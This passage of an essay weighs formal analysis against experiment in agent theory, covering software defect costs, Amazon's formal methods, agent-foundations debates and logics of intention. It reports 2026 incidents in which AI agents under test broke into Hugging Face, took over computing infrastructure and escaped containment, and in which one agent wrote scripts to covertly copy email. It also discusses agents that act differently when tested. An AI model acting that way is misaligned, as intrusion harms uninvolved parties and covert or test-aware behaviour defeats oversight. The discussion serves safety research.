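Software engineers have a well-known reason for checking early. Boehm and Basili write that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than doing so during requirements and design. They write "often" because the ratio is closer to five to one for small, noncritical systems, and a good architecture can keep the ratio down even in large ones. *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001), an article on the software writer Steve McConnell's website, gives a figure of 50 to 200 times for faulty requirements, citing a 1988 paper by Boehm and Philip Papaccio.

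In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for the evidence behind the claim that software problems get harder to fix the longer they are left, and found surprisingly little. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* or related work, which used data from large systems of the 1970s. One later report listed nine sources for the effect, but only Boehm's book rested on real project data, and several of the others were fictitious examples. Some newer evidence existed on both sides, including ratios of 117 and 137 to one that industry experts reported for large projects, but the raw data were no longer available.

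The team then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had recorded the stages at which each defect was introduced and removed. To estimate how long a fix took, the researchers divided the time spent on a review or test by the number of defects it found. If anything, this should have made late fixes appear to take longer, because a long test that finds few defects gives a high figure per defect.

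They still found no large increase. A mistake in the requirements took a median of 13 minutes to fix during the requirements review, 10 minutes in unit testing (which tests one piece of the program at a time), 33 minutes when developers combined the pieces, and 24 minutes in the test of the whole system. These differences were not statistically significant. The only significant increase was for mistakes made in planning, which took 8 minutes to fix in the requirements review and 24 in unit testing.

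However, the study doesn't show that early checking is useless. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers review their own work and then inspect each other's. These teams removed 44 per cent of the defects before coding began. Late fixes may have taken little effort partly because the teams had already caught the worst mistakes, although Menzies and colleagues doubt that the method alone could have removed such a large effect. Most of the projects were also small, with a median length of 61 days, and the data stop at delivery, while Boehm's most famous figure is for fixes made after delivery. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies also reported steep increases before delivery, which should have appeared in the new data.

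The value of analysing an agent theory before implementing it depends most on how much work a mistake would destroy. The model assumed that a flaw makes the whole implementation worthless. If a programmer can repair the flaw in 13 minutes, those 13 minutes should replace *c* in the formula, and a month of prior analysis is a waste. Adding the missing words to Fasli's preference rule would probably be a quick repair of this kind. But if a system assumes that agents share all their beliefs, and they don't, the programmer may have to discard most of the program. Dignum and Sonenberg's argument therefore applies mainly to mistakes in the basic assumptions, and analysts should look for those first.

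### Design faults at Amazon

Some of the best evidence that analysis can find serious mistakes comes from Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes how engineers there used TLA+, a specification language based on set theory and logic. An engineer writes down how the system should work and what must always be true, for example that it never loses data it has agreed to store. A program called a model checker then goes through every possible sequence of events in a small version of the design. If the design can break one of the rules, the model checker returns a sequence that leads to the failure. This sequence is a countermodel in the sense used earlier, and engineers can find it without running the real system.

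One of the designs was DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer responsible for its copying and recovery mechanisms had tested the code extensively, with simulated network failures and long runs on real hardware, and had written informal proofs that caught several mistakes in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker found that a particular combination of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps. Even with only two possible events at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, so it's not surprising that the tests had missed it.

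By 2015, Amazon engineers had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and Newcombe and colleagues say that it helped with every one. These reports come from people who promoted the method inside the company, and they include no comparison group of similar systems. The DynamoDB case also doesn't quite show that analysing first saves time, because the engineer wrote the specification after much of the testing. He says that if he had known about TLA+, he would have used it from the start, and the product would probably have reached the market sooner.

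The engineers acknowledge that the method has limits. In 2015, they knew of no practical way to predict one kind of failure from a specification. When a server slows down for a moment, its clients may give up waiting and resend their requests. The extra requests slow the server further, and the service can become unusable even though its logic is correct.

*Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (Brooker and Desai, 2025), a follow-up ten years later, reports that engineers now run simulations to study such breakdowns and can build some of these simulations from their existing specifications. In 2015 engineers reportedly needed two or three weeks to get useful results from TLA+, but the follow-up reports that many later engineers struggled with it. The company therefore adopted P, a language in which developers describe a system as a set of communicating machines. The team behind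 S3, Amazon's main storage service, used P when it changed the service so that customers always read the latest version of their data, and removed several design mistakes early on.

Since 2023, another tool has compared the logs of running systems with their P specifications. This is close to the parallel development that Dignum and Sonenberg recommended, with the same formal description used before, during and after implementation. But it also fits what Edmonds asked for, because Amazon's engineers specified particular systems that people were building and reported what they found. Their success is a good argument for analysing designs before relying on them, but we can't infer much from it about the value of publishing a general logic of belief that nobody has used.

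### How the costs have changed by 2026

The point about cheap computing in *How Formal Logic Can Fail to be Useful* is more convincing now than it was in 2002. When Dignum and Sonenberg wrote their reply, testing a theory of agents usually meant programming the agents from scratch. In 2026, someone can make a rough paper buyer in an afternoon by giving a language model the two-line specification, a price list and a way to place orders, then run it through two hundred simulated months and count how often it overspends. If an implementation takes one working day and *f* is still 0.4, analysis is worth doing first only if it takes no more than about three hours.

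Analysis has become easier too. AI systems can write mathematical proofs, and a proof checker such as Lean can verify every step. Brooker and Desai expected language models to help developers write formal models and specifications as well. If *a* and *c* both fell to a tenth of their old values, the comparison between them would not change. It therefore matters which has fallen further, and this probably varies widely. It is easy to try out a purchasing agent but hard to try out a new hospital system, and some theorems remain difficult for both people and machines.

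Neither change removes the need to define a theory's terms. If a language model writes that it will order from one supplier and then orders from another, it may have dropped an intention or never had one. Someone has to define "intention" for such a system before two hundred runs can count for or against a theory of it. Given Fasli's printed formula and her definition of reliability, a proof checker would confirm that a reliable agent may break a promise whenever it prefers something else. A person would still have to notice that "reliable" should not mean this.

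Tests that are easy to run may even make general results more valuable. Two hundred runs test one language model with one set of instructions, and the office may replace that model within months. The argument that no program can obey both the stock rule and the budget rule on a bad day also applies to the next model.

On the other hand, if AI makes formal papers easy to produce, there will be more of them but no more time to read them, which makes Edmonds's complaint about overloaded audiences more serious. If an author can test a theory in an afternoon, it seems fair to expect the test before publication. Dignum and Sonenberg's argument is still a good one where tests remain slow for reasons unrelated to programming. For example, a theory of how rival firms' purchasing agents will affect paper prices over five years of real trading can't be fully tested in less than five years.

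## The case that the decisive experiments are not available in time

Dignum and Sonenberg were concerned with slow experiments. Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that nobody can run the experiment they need until it is too late to use the result. They work in agent foundations, a field whose name comes from a technical research agenda that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in December 2014. According to a later update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), the institute put "Agent Foundations" in the agenda's title to distinguish it from a second agenda.

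### Why Alex Altair runs no experiments

Alex Altair has worked on agent foundations since 2022. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025), he writes that people sometimes ask researchers in the field what experiments they plan. To him this is like asking why he hasn't soldered together a prototype. He spends his time reading mathematics, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and he gives four reasons for working this way:

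1. Powerful agents don't exist yet, so nobody can test them.
2. He expects them to be fatally dangerous by default, so it wouldn't be worth building one just to learn from it.
3. Current AI models don't show the phenomenon he wants to understand.
4. He already has enough facts about agents, and what he lacks is an understanding of them.

The fourth reason is the most ambitious. Altair accepts that chemists need experiments, because many different laws of matter would fit our everyday observations. But he thinks we already know the laws underlying AI, such as the mathematics of computation, and want to know their consequences. One example is how many AI systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as money or computing power. He believes the answers to his questions already follow from what we know, just as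 axioms determine whether a conjecture is true.

But an answer can follow from known facts and still be very hard to work out. In the halting problem, for example, a program's code and input already determine whether it will stop, but sometimes the practical way to find out is to run it and watch. So even if Altair is right that we have all the facts, experiments might still answer some questions faster.

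In his earlier *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair gives a simpler reason for putting theory first. In most fields, people learn by building prototypes and fixing what goes wrong. With AI, he writes, we may not get more than one chance to build something safe. He adds that since companies are building powerful AI anyway, other researchers have to study those systems as they appear, and for them experiments are essential. So he is defending a division of labour in which some people do only theory. He says he isn't against experiments, but that if he ran one now, it would be to look scientific.

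### What a test can miss

The agenda gives another reason to distrust tests. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a makeshift radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. The search wouldn't have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

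Suppose the office tests its paper buyer on 300 simulated orders and it never overspends. If it overspent on one order in a hundred, the chance of this result would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 per cent, so the office can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But this calculation assumes that the simulated orders are like the real ones. If the program can recognise a simulated supplier and behaves differently with real ones, a longer test won't help. Soares and Fallenstein expect very capable agents with the wrong goals to have a reason to deceive their operators, so the assumption could fail in the most dangerous cases.

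They conclude that we also need a formal understanding of why a system should work. This consists of a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this system solves it. They accept that the explanation has to wait for a practical design, but they think work on the problem statement can start now.

The main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal solution: list every possible continuation of the game as a branching tree, then work back from the final positions to the best move. Nobody can build the whole tree, but the idea shows programmers what a practical chess program should approximate.

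Readers of the agenda disputed this comparison in *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. One doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before advanced AI existed, and thought the two would have to develop together. Another objection was that engineers who knew the laws of physics still needed extensive practical experimentation to build long bridges and aircraft. MIRI's side agreed that experiments are necessary both before and after the theory, and argued only that the AI systems of 2014 were too far from general intelligence to be worth experimenting on for this purpose.

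The comparison with chess is also less convincing because Shannon started with complete rules and an exact definition of winning, which we don't have for agency. Mark Friedenbach, who took part in the discussion, doubted that general intelligence has an ideal solution as chess does. He described the human mind as a large, changing collection of learned rules of thumb, and compared the search for the function behind it to the search for El Dorado. His opponent answered that a solution for a computer with unlimited power should be easier to find than a practical one, so if nobody can describe even that, we are still confused about the problem. This seems right, but a solution that needs unlimited computing power may have little in common with the systems people eventually build.

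### Curing a disease that has not appeared

Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment researchers produce knowledge, compares their task (getting an AI system to pursue what people want) to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. Scientists normally propose a model, make a prediction and check it. Engineers try something, see how it fails and improve it. Shimi thinks both methods are still useful in alignment, but that neither offers its usual guarantees when the system doesn't exist yet. He suggests also borrowing from theoretical computer science, because its researchers are good at learning about things they can't measure directly.

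He uses this approach to interpret the arguments for instrumental convergence. A small version with the paper buyer shows how they work. Suppose the agent can sign an exclusive contract with supplier A, or stay free and later choose between B and C. We don't know which supplier it will prefer, so we consider every possible ranking:

| Ranking, best first | Better choice |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | Sign |
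| A, C, B | Sign |
| B, A, C | Stay free |
| B, C, A | Stay free |
| C, A, B | Stay free |
| C, B, A | Stay free |

Staying free is better for four of the six rankings. With nine other suppliers instead of two, it would be better for nine in ten. Alex Turner and his colleagues have proved more general theorems of this kind without needing to build an agent. The theorems show that under certain conditions most goals give an agent a reason to keep its options open.

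However, the theorem is about the number of possible goals, and we can't infer from it which of them a real agent will have. If the office can give its program a goal that ranks A first, it doesn't matter that such goals are rare. Shimi acknowledges this and treats the result as a sign that the behaviour will be hard to avoid. To find out which goals training produces, researchers have to train a system and examine it.

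Shimi also borrows the idea of reducing one problem to another. If an easier problem has no solution, a harder version of it has none either. Some people object to worrying about an AI missing our "true" values, because our values keep changing. Shimi answers that a moving target is presumably harder to hit than a fixed one, so any proof that the fixed one can't be hit would cover both. He adds that people still dispute whether the moving target is harder. Such a proof can save people years of attempts, but only if they have correctly judged which problem is harder.

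### What Turing could settle by proof

Altair's favourite comparison is with the theory of computation. He doesn't think Archimedes could have worked it out, because nothing in his experience suggested the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have done so if they had needed to, without waiting for transistors. On this view, a theorist needs enough experience to find the right concepts and can then develop the theory by proof.

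Altair also writes that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters on the essay, gjm and dsj, questioned this, and Altair replied that he wasn't very confident about it. Turing's 1936 paper answered the question, from pure mathematics, of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given statement of logic is provable. His theory turned out to be useful for building computers, but he wasn't trying to build one at the time. This matters because Altair wants to develop a theory for a particular practical purpose before a deadline.

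The rest of the comparison with Turing is stronger. In 1936 a "computer" was usually a person who did calculations. Turing described how such a person, working with a pencil and squared paper, looks at a symbol, perhaps changes it, moves to another square, and remembers which stage of the work they have reached. He used this description to define a computing machine, then proved that one such machine can imitate all the others and that there are problems none of them can solve. Both results apply to computers that engineers built decades later. Researchers who study agents can likewise draw on a lifetime of watching people pursue goals.

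But Turing couldn't prove that his definition captured everything we mean by calculation. People accepted it partly because Alonzo Church and others had started from different definitions and arrived at the same class of computable functions. The theory of agents has no such agreement between definitions yet. Fasli found a long list of rival attitudes and logics, and Altair says that he and his colleagues aren't sure which mathematical objects they should study. If several independent definitions of an agent turned out to be equivalent, that would be good evidence for his approach, without any experiment.

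An anonymous critic who commented on the essay thinks computation may be an exception, since most of our intuitive ideas have never received a neat formal theory. Mateusz Bagiński, who is more sympathetic to Altair, also leaves the question open. He suggests that agents may be more like the complex systems studied in biology, where one can prove a few things but has to observe or simulate the rest. If so, the facts we already know won't be enough. Biologists, for example, measured how an animal's energy use grows with its size long before anyone derived the pattern from a theory of how bodies distribute resources.

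The critic also points out that proofs about computation leave out constants that matter in practice. Suppose one program needs 10<sup>9</sup> × *n*<sup>2</sup> steps for a problem of size *n*, and another needs 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Theorists would call the first efficient and the second inefficient, but the second is faster for every problem up to size 40. But the research group Dovetail, in its statement *How theory can help AI safety*, points out that software engineers constantly use such classifications without calculating exact numbers of steps. Dovetail hopes for similarly rough results about agents, for example that a certain type of training almost never produces a certain type of behaviour.

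The same statement mentions chaos theory, which gives a strong reason not to try to forecast the weather a month ahead. But as Dovetail says, that argument combines theorems with observations of what kind of system the weather is. Altair's examples from physics also depended on a great deal of data. He notes that nuclear physicists got their first reactions and detonations mostly right. But before Enrico Fermi's team built a pile that could sustain a chain reaction, it built a long series of smaller ones that couldn't. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. These physicists couldn't safely learn everything by trial and error, but they could make measurements below the dangerous threshold, and they went wrong where they had assumed something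 instead of measuring it.

### Forgotten theories and forgotten experiments

The anonymous critic mainly objects to examples like Turing and Einstein, because we remember the abstract ideas that later proved useful and forget the much larger number that didn't. The critic thinks most pure mathematics will never have a practical use, and that for each elegant theory that fits the world there are countless similar ones that don't. We can therefore learn little from a list of famous successes about how likely a new theory is to succeed.

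The commenter aysja replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and nobody takes this as a reason to stop doing them. Aysja also thinks success rates are the wrong measure because they ignore how much each success is worth. Galileo's concept of velocity at an instant, Shannon's information theory and Turing's machines came largely from abstract thought, and in aysja's view such ideas account for a large share of scientific progress.

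Suppose that 5 out of 1,000 theoretical projects succeed and each success is worth 500 units, while 200 out of 1,000 experimental projects succeed and each success is worth 10. The theorists produce 2,500 units and the experimenters 2,000, although the experimenters succeed forty times as often. So aysja is right that success rates alone can't show which kind of research produces more value.

However, this calculation assumes that people can tell which five theories are correct. If they acted on all 1,000, and each mistaken one cost them 5 units, the 995 mistakes would cost 4,975 and the theorists' total would fall to −2,475. In reply to aysja, the critic similarly argues that scientists used experiments to test and correct those famous theories and to eliminate their rivals. Being unable to identify mistaken theories is a serious problem in AI safety, because somebody who trusts one might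 confidently build a dangerous system. Mathematicians can identify theories with faulty proofs, but they can't tell from the proofs alone whether the assumptions fit real agents.

### Humans and language models as test cases

The critic also suspects that theories of agents can already be tested. Humans are intelligent and pursue goals, at least some of the time, and language models are cheap to run and easy to question. If a theory of agents explains nothing about either, the critic sees no reason to expect it to apply to the first really powerful AI, which may be just as messy. Nate Showell, another commenter, compares agent foundations to string theory, whose subject matter also puts most experiments out of reach.

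Altair answered that both had misunderstood him. He wants a theory of agency in general, not a description of an idealised superintelligence, and it should make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. When he says he can't think of a relevant experiment, he means something like training a neural network this week. He constantly asks himself whether his assumptions fit reality, but he doesn't yet have a theory that makes strong claims, so there isn't much to check.

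This makes his position more reasonable and less unusual. If the finished theory will make predictions about current systems, experiments on those systems will be relevant to it, and the disagreement is mostly about when to start them. Even Edmonds did not object to what researchers do before they present their work. But the reply also weakens the third of Altair's four reasons, that current models are irrelevant to his question. His theory can make predictions about them only if they show at least part of the phenomenon, which would make them relevant.

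Cole Wyeth, who also took part in the discussion, gave an example of a test that somebody had already run. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the simpler ones. No computer can carry it out exactly. Wyeth had predicted that language models would do reasonably well at a task based on this ideal without extra training, and he reported that they apparently do. He calls the connection very loose, but he still made a prediction from an abstract account of learning, and it could have failed.

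It is fair to ask why there aren't more examples like this. In the comments on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*, a 2026 LessWrong post, someone who had given a talk on the field at a university in Tokyo lists questions that its theories should be able to answer. They include how Gemini, Google's language model, updates its beliefs and which theory of decision-making best describes ChatGPT. The speaker would be pleased to see researchers either apply the mathematics successfully or find out why it doesn't help. The failures could be especially useful, since they might show which assumption to drop.

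### What AI agents did in 2026

When Altair published his essay in August 2025, he could say that existing models didn't display the phenomenon he cared about. This is harder to say after the events of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its agents. *‘Significant loss of control’*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that the agents intruded on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers, and that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told an audience that the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported on a British safety evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online.

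Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents got out of the closed environments meant to contain them, but argues that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that hides the important issues. OpenAI said that the agents' actions were unintended and a by-product of their attempts to solve the test.

This is a good reason not to imagine that the agents rebelled, but the events are still relevant to agent foundations because the argument for instrumental convergence never required a rebellion. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2014 that more resources help with nearly all goals, so an agent may try to take them whatever its goal is. An agent that breaks into another company's computers because the answers might be there at least roughly fits their description.

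The incidents don't prove that the theory is right, either. An agent might break into computers because doing so serves its goal, or because its training gave it a habit of attacking any computer it can reach. Researchers could try to test which explanation is right in a sealed simulation, giving agents good evidence that another company has the answers in half of the runs and good evidence that it has nothing useful in the rest. If agents break in because it serves their goal, break-ins should be much rarer in the second group. If break-ins are equally common in both groups, habit is the better explanation.

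The Hindustan Times also describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to someone who had no right to see it, though it never ran them. OpenAI said it was uncertain of the cause but suspected the way it had trained models to resist prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in the text an agent reads. A general theorem about agents would hardly have predicted this behavior. The obvious way to check OpenAI's suspicion is to train otherwise similar models with and without that part of the training and compare them.

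So the claim that current models don't show the phenomenon is no longer convincing if the phenomenon is taking harmful steps nobody asked for in pursuit of a goal. It may still be true if the phenomenon is being impossible for people to stop, or being able to outwit everyone who examines them. People survived these accidents and could learn from them, so there may be several warnings before a fatal one, which counts against the claim that we may have only one chance. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test and harmed a company that had no part in the test, so Altair's worry that the experiment itself could be the disaster looks more realistic than it did in 2025.

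Participants in the 2026 discussion disagree about how much we can learn about far more capable agents from experiments on today's. One holds that empirical work on a superintelligence that doesn't exist is "strictly impossible", so most empirical safety research has unknown relevance. Another strongly rejects the conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from current systems. This commenter argues that many kinds of mind are possible and that which kind we end up with will probably depend on the path we take. Researchers should therefore study the systems that companies are building and make sure their theories are about the relevant kind of agent. The commenter is also sceptical of attempts to prove things about all possible minds. The first participant replied that a future AI might invent a completely new type of AI, in which case we could learn less from the path.

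Both could be partly right. Experiments are most informative about the next few generations of models, which will probably resemble the present ones. General theorems might still apply after a complete change of design, if the new systems satisfy the theorems' assumptions. But the first systems that could do great damage may well be among those next few generations, for which the case for experiments is strong.

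### Theory has a deadline too

Powerful agents that arrive before anyone can safely test them may also arrive before anyone has a useful theory. Altair wrote in 2025 that he had been working for more than three years and wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. Eliezer Yudkowsky, once the best-known advocate of agent foundations, has said that too little time is left for it to have much effect.

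David Manheim, who defends mathematical work on AI safety, calls that conclusion premature. He concedes that such work is unlikely to make AI safe within a few years, and he doesn't want anyone to neglect more urgent research for it. But nobody knows how much time is left, and laws or treaties might provide more. He also thinks methods that are good enough for human-level AI may fail for far more capable systems, so people will need deeper theory later even if they manage without it now. He doubts that theorists are taking much away from other safety research, since many of them wouldn't be as good at experiments on language models.

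Manheim also claims that practical researchers already use ideas from earlier foundational work. When readers asked for examples, he mentioned research on AI systems that learn a different goal from the intended one. He connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what we care about once someone optimises it hard. One reader objected that the early work on this wasn't mathematical. Manheim replied that people could call it foundational conceptual research if they preferred. That reply is fair if the question is whether analysis can be useful without experiments, but it gives less support to the view that the analysis must consist of theorems.

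The 2026 post's argument about time depends on what people would do with the extra years. It describes a hypothetical treaty that freezes AI at the level of current models until people are sure that the next one is safe. Theorists would have longer to find their definitions, but experimenters would also have a fixed set of systems to study and, the author hopes, a great deal of money to study them. A commenter objected that no test of a model's behaviour can rule out that it is hiding something. To decide when to end the freeze, people would need a theory of what else to look for inside the model, and experiments to check whether they can find it.

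## Can errors be found without a running system?

If theorists have to work before the systems they care about exist, they need some other way to catch their mistakes. The usual method has four steps:

1. State the definitions and rules exactly.
2. Derive a consequence from them.
3. Compare it with a case in which almost everyone agrees on the right answer.
4. If the two conflict, repair the definition or give it up.

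*Representing Intentional Notions*, part of Wooldridge and Jennings's survey, finds two faults in the obvious translation of Janine's belief about the father of Zeus into ordinary logic. The translation is ungrammatical, because it applies "believes" to a whole sentence where the grammar allows only a name. It also implies that Janine believes the same thing about Jupiter, though she may not know that Jupiter is another name for Zeus. A program could detect the grammatical fault, but to object to the conclusion, someone has to know that people can be ignorant of a god's other name. The method therefore depends on which cases people compare the theory with.

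### Does a dental patient intend the pain?

Suppose an agent intends to have a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. Most people wouldn't say it intends to be in pain. It doesn't take steps to make sure the filling hurts, and if the dentist offers an injection, it accepts. The side-effect problem is how to define intention so that an agent can foresee a consequence of its plan without intending it.

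Possible-worlds semantics makes this surprisingly difficult. Let *f* be "the agent has a tooth filled" and *p* "the agent is in pain". Call the worlds compatible with the agent's beliefs its belief-worlds, and those compatible with its intentions its intention-worlds. We make three assumptions:

- The agent believes that fillings hurt, so "if *f*, then *p*" is true in every belief-world.
- The agent intends to have the filling, so *f* is true in every intention-world.
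- Every intention-world is also a belief-world.

The agent has the filling in every intention-world. Each of these worlds is also a belief-world, so "if *f*, then *p*" is true in it, and the agent is in pain there. Since *p* is true in every intention-world, the agent intends the pain.

The third assumption, the inclusion, is the obvious one to drop, although there is a good reason for it. It keeps agents from aiming at situations that they believe are impossible. Without it, we can build a countermodel from three worlds:

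| World | Filling | Pain | Belief-world | Intention-world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | no | yes | no |
| C | yes | no | no | yes |

The agent believes that fillings hurt, because this is true in A and B. It intends the filling, because it has one in both A and C. But it doesn't intend the pain, because there is none in C.

Dropping the inclusion lets C, a world with a painless filling, help determine what the agent intends even though the agent believes C is impossible. If C were the only intention-world, the agent would intend a painless filling while believing that none exists. Anyone who drops the inclusion therefore needs another rule to keep intentions realistic.

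There is also a less obvious drawback. If *p* instead stands for "the agent opens its mouth", the same table shows that an agent can intend to have a filling, believe that this requires opening its mouth, and not intend to open it. Here we would want the intention to carry over, since opening the mouth is a step towards the filling. But the formulas only express that one thing always accompanies another, so something else in the theory or the program has to distinguish a necessary step from a side effect.

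Not everyone would accept the clear case, either. In English law, a jury may find that someone intended a death they foresaw as virtually certain, even if they didn't want it. The derivation shows that the three assumptions lead to intended pain regardless of our view of the case, but it can't show whether that result is a mistake.

### Cohen and Levesque, and their critics

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, claim to show how agents can avoid intending all the side effects they foresee. They still require every goal-world to be a belief-world, so an agent has as a goal anything it believes to be inevitable, including the pain. But they define intention as a special kind of persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal if it wants something to become true later, believes that it isn't true yet, and won't give it up until it believes that it has succeeded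 or that success is impossible.

This lets the patient drop the pain as a goal if they later hear of a painless method, and still want the filling. Their commitment to the pain wasn't persistent, so they never intended the pain.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this works only if the agent might change its mind about fillings. A patient who will always believe that fillings hurt has no occasion to drop the goal of being in pain while keeping the goal of getting a filling, so, apart from trivial cases, the patient intends the pain. The objection seems good, because whether you intend something shouldn't depend on how stubbornly you believe it will happen.

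In their own theory, intention is a basic attitude alongside belief and goals, and each world is a tree whose branches are different possible futures. For example, a single belief-world may have one branch with a painful filling and another with no filling. Every belief-world must have a goal-world that can be made by cutting branches off it, and every goal-world must have an intention-world that can be made the same way. But there may also be extra goal-worlds and intention-worlds that don't come from any belief-world.

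In the dental example, one intention-world keeps only the branch with the painful filling, and an extra one contains a painless filling. The agent intends neither the pain nor a painless filling, because neither occurs in both worlds. More generally, the agent believes it has at least one way of getting whatever it intends. Rao and Georgeff thus replace the inclusion with a weaker rule that still excludes the unrealistic intentions.

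Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that their logic still has the problem of logical omniscience, which affects intentions as well as beliefs. For example, an agent that intends to pay the dentist also intends to pay the dentist or rob him, because the second follows logically from the first.

The 1991 technical note also contains a slip that, read literally, undoes the solution. As printed, the condition meant to make agents aware of their intentions requires every intention-world to be a belief-world of each belief-world. The theory also assumes that agents believe they have the beliefs they have, which makes every belief-world of a belief-world a belief-world of the agent. Together, these make every intention-world one of the agent's belief-worlds, so the patient again intends the pain. The explanation after the formula describes a different link between the worlds, so the slip is probably one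 wrong letter, and a programmer who followed the explanation would not have had the problem.

### Goals that come true by themselves

Munindar Singh had argued in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that a theory of commitment must relate it to the rationality of agents with limited resources. In 1992 he published a critique of Cohen and Levesque that had little to do with side effects. His most striking objection was to a theorem about persistent goals. Cohen and Levesque had assumed that no agent goes on wanting to achieve something forever, which sounds harmless, but it leads to a strange result:

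1. An agent drops a persistent goal only when it believes that it has achieved it or that it can't.
2. By the assumption, the agent has to drop the goal at some point.
3. If it never comes to believe that the goal is impossible, it must come to believe that it has achieved it.
4. If its beliefs on the subject are always correct, the goal must come true.

This argument doesn't require anyone to act. Singh's example was a persistent goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, should stand on top of Mount Everest. Singh could have this goal, never decide that it was impossible, and always know whether Kohl was up there. According to the theorem, Kohl would then get to the top, even if neither of them had tried to make it happen.

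Rao and Georgeff had noticed a similar weakness in their own theory. They proved that an agent that keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded will eventually believe so. Their proof, too, assumes that no agent keeps an intention forever. But they pointed out in the same paper that the result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. They then proved a better theorem about agents that do only what they intend and don't lose the relevant beliefs.

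In *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007) accept Singh's two other objections and try to meet them. One is that, under the theory, an agent can't intentionally do the same thing twice in a row. To intend an action, the agent must have the persistent goal of having just done it, and must therefore believe that it hasn't just done it. A lumberjack knows when he has just swung his axe, so his next swing can't be intentional. Creel and colleagues reply that each swing should have an intended result, and the second is meant to produce a deeper cut.

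The other objection is about incomplete plans. Singh imagines someone in a cafeteria who has orders for tea and coffee and picks up a cup before deciding which to pour. On Cohen and Levesque's definition, a person intends a sequence of actions only if they are committed to believing, just before they start, that they are about to do all of it. This person hasn't chosen a drink when they pick up the cup, so by that definition they don't serve either one intentionally. Creel and colleagues solve this by separating weak intention, which doesn't require a complete plan, from strong intention, which does.

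To stop goals from coming true by themselves, they assume that agents don't procrastinate forever. If an agent has a persistent goal and doesn't come to think it impossible before dropping it, the agent must at some point form a strong intention, which means believing that its own next actions will achieve the goal. This assumption deals with Kohl, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose a football fan has the persistent goal that her team should win the cup, and never loses hope. At some point she must believe that she is about to win it for them, even if the team wins without her help. The assumption should probably apply only to goals that an agent can achieve by itself.

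Creel and colleagues also say that their version still has some of the side-effect problem. So fifteen years after Singh's critique, people were still removing faults from the theory, and a repair could introduce a new one. But each fault was easy to check once somebody had pointed it out, and nobody needed to build an agent.

### Load, wait, shoot

The next example is a test of a rule that many researchers expected to work. Predicting an action's effects with logic requires stating what the action leaves unchanged as well as what it changes. Most actions leave almost everything unchanged, so this would take an enormous number of axioms. The frame problem is how to avoid writing them all.

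John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a general rule: a fact stays true through an event unless something about the event is abnormal for that fact. We then assume as few abnormalities as the axioms allow. For example, nothing suggests that eating breakfast puts people to sleep, so we conclude that someone who was awake before breakfast is awake afterwards. This way of minimising abnormalities is called circumscription. It belongs to a family of "nonmonotonic" logics, in which new information can make us withdraw an earlier conclusion.

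Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, noticed that logicians were studying the technical details of these logics while people with practical problems used them informally. Hardly anyone had checked that the logics gave the right answers to those problems. They chose an example in which the right answer was obvious, now known as the Yale shooting problem. It has four axioms:

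- Fred is alive at the start.
- After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
- If someone shoots Fred with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and this is an abnormality for the fact that he was alive.
- Every fact stays true through every event unless there is an abnormality.

Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots Fred. The axioms include nothing that could happen to the gun during the wait, so it should still be loaded, and we would expect Fred to be dead.

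To apply McCarthy's rule, we look for minimal models, which are models whose abnormalities can't be reduced to a smaller selection of the same ones. There is always at least one abnormality. If the gun is still loaded after the wait, the shot is abnormal for Fred's being alive. If it isn't, then the wait was abnormal for the gun's being loaded. This leaves two minimal models, with one abnormality each:

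| | Fred dies | The gun unloads itself |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, loaded | alive, loaded |
| After waiting | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
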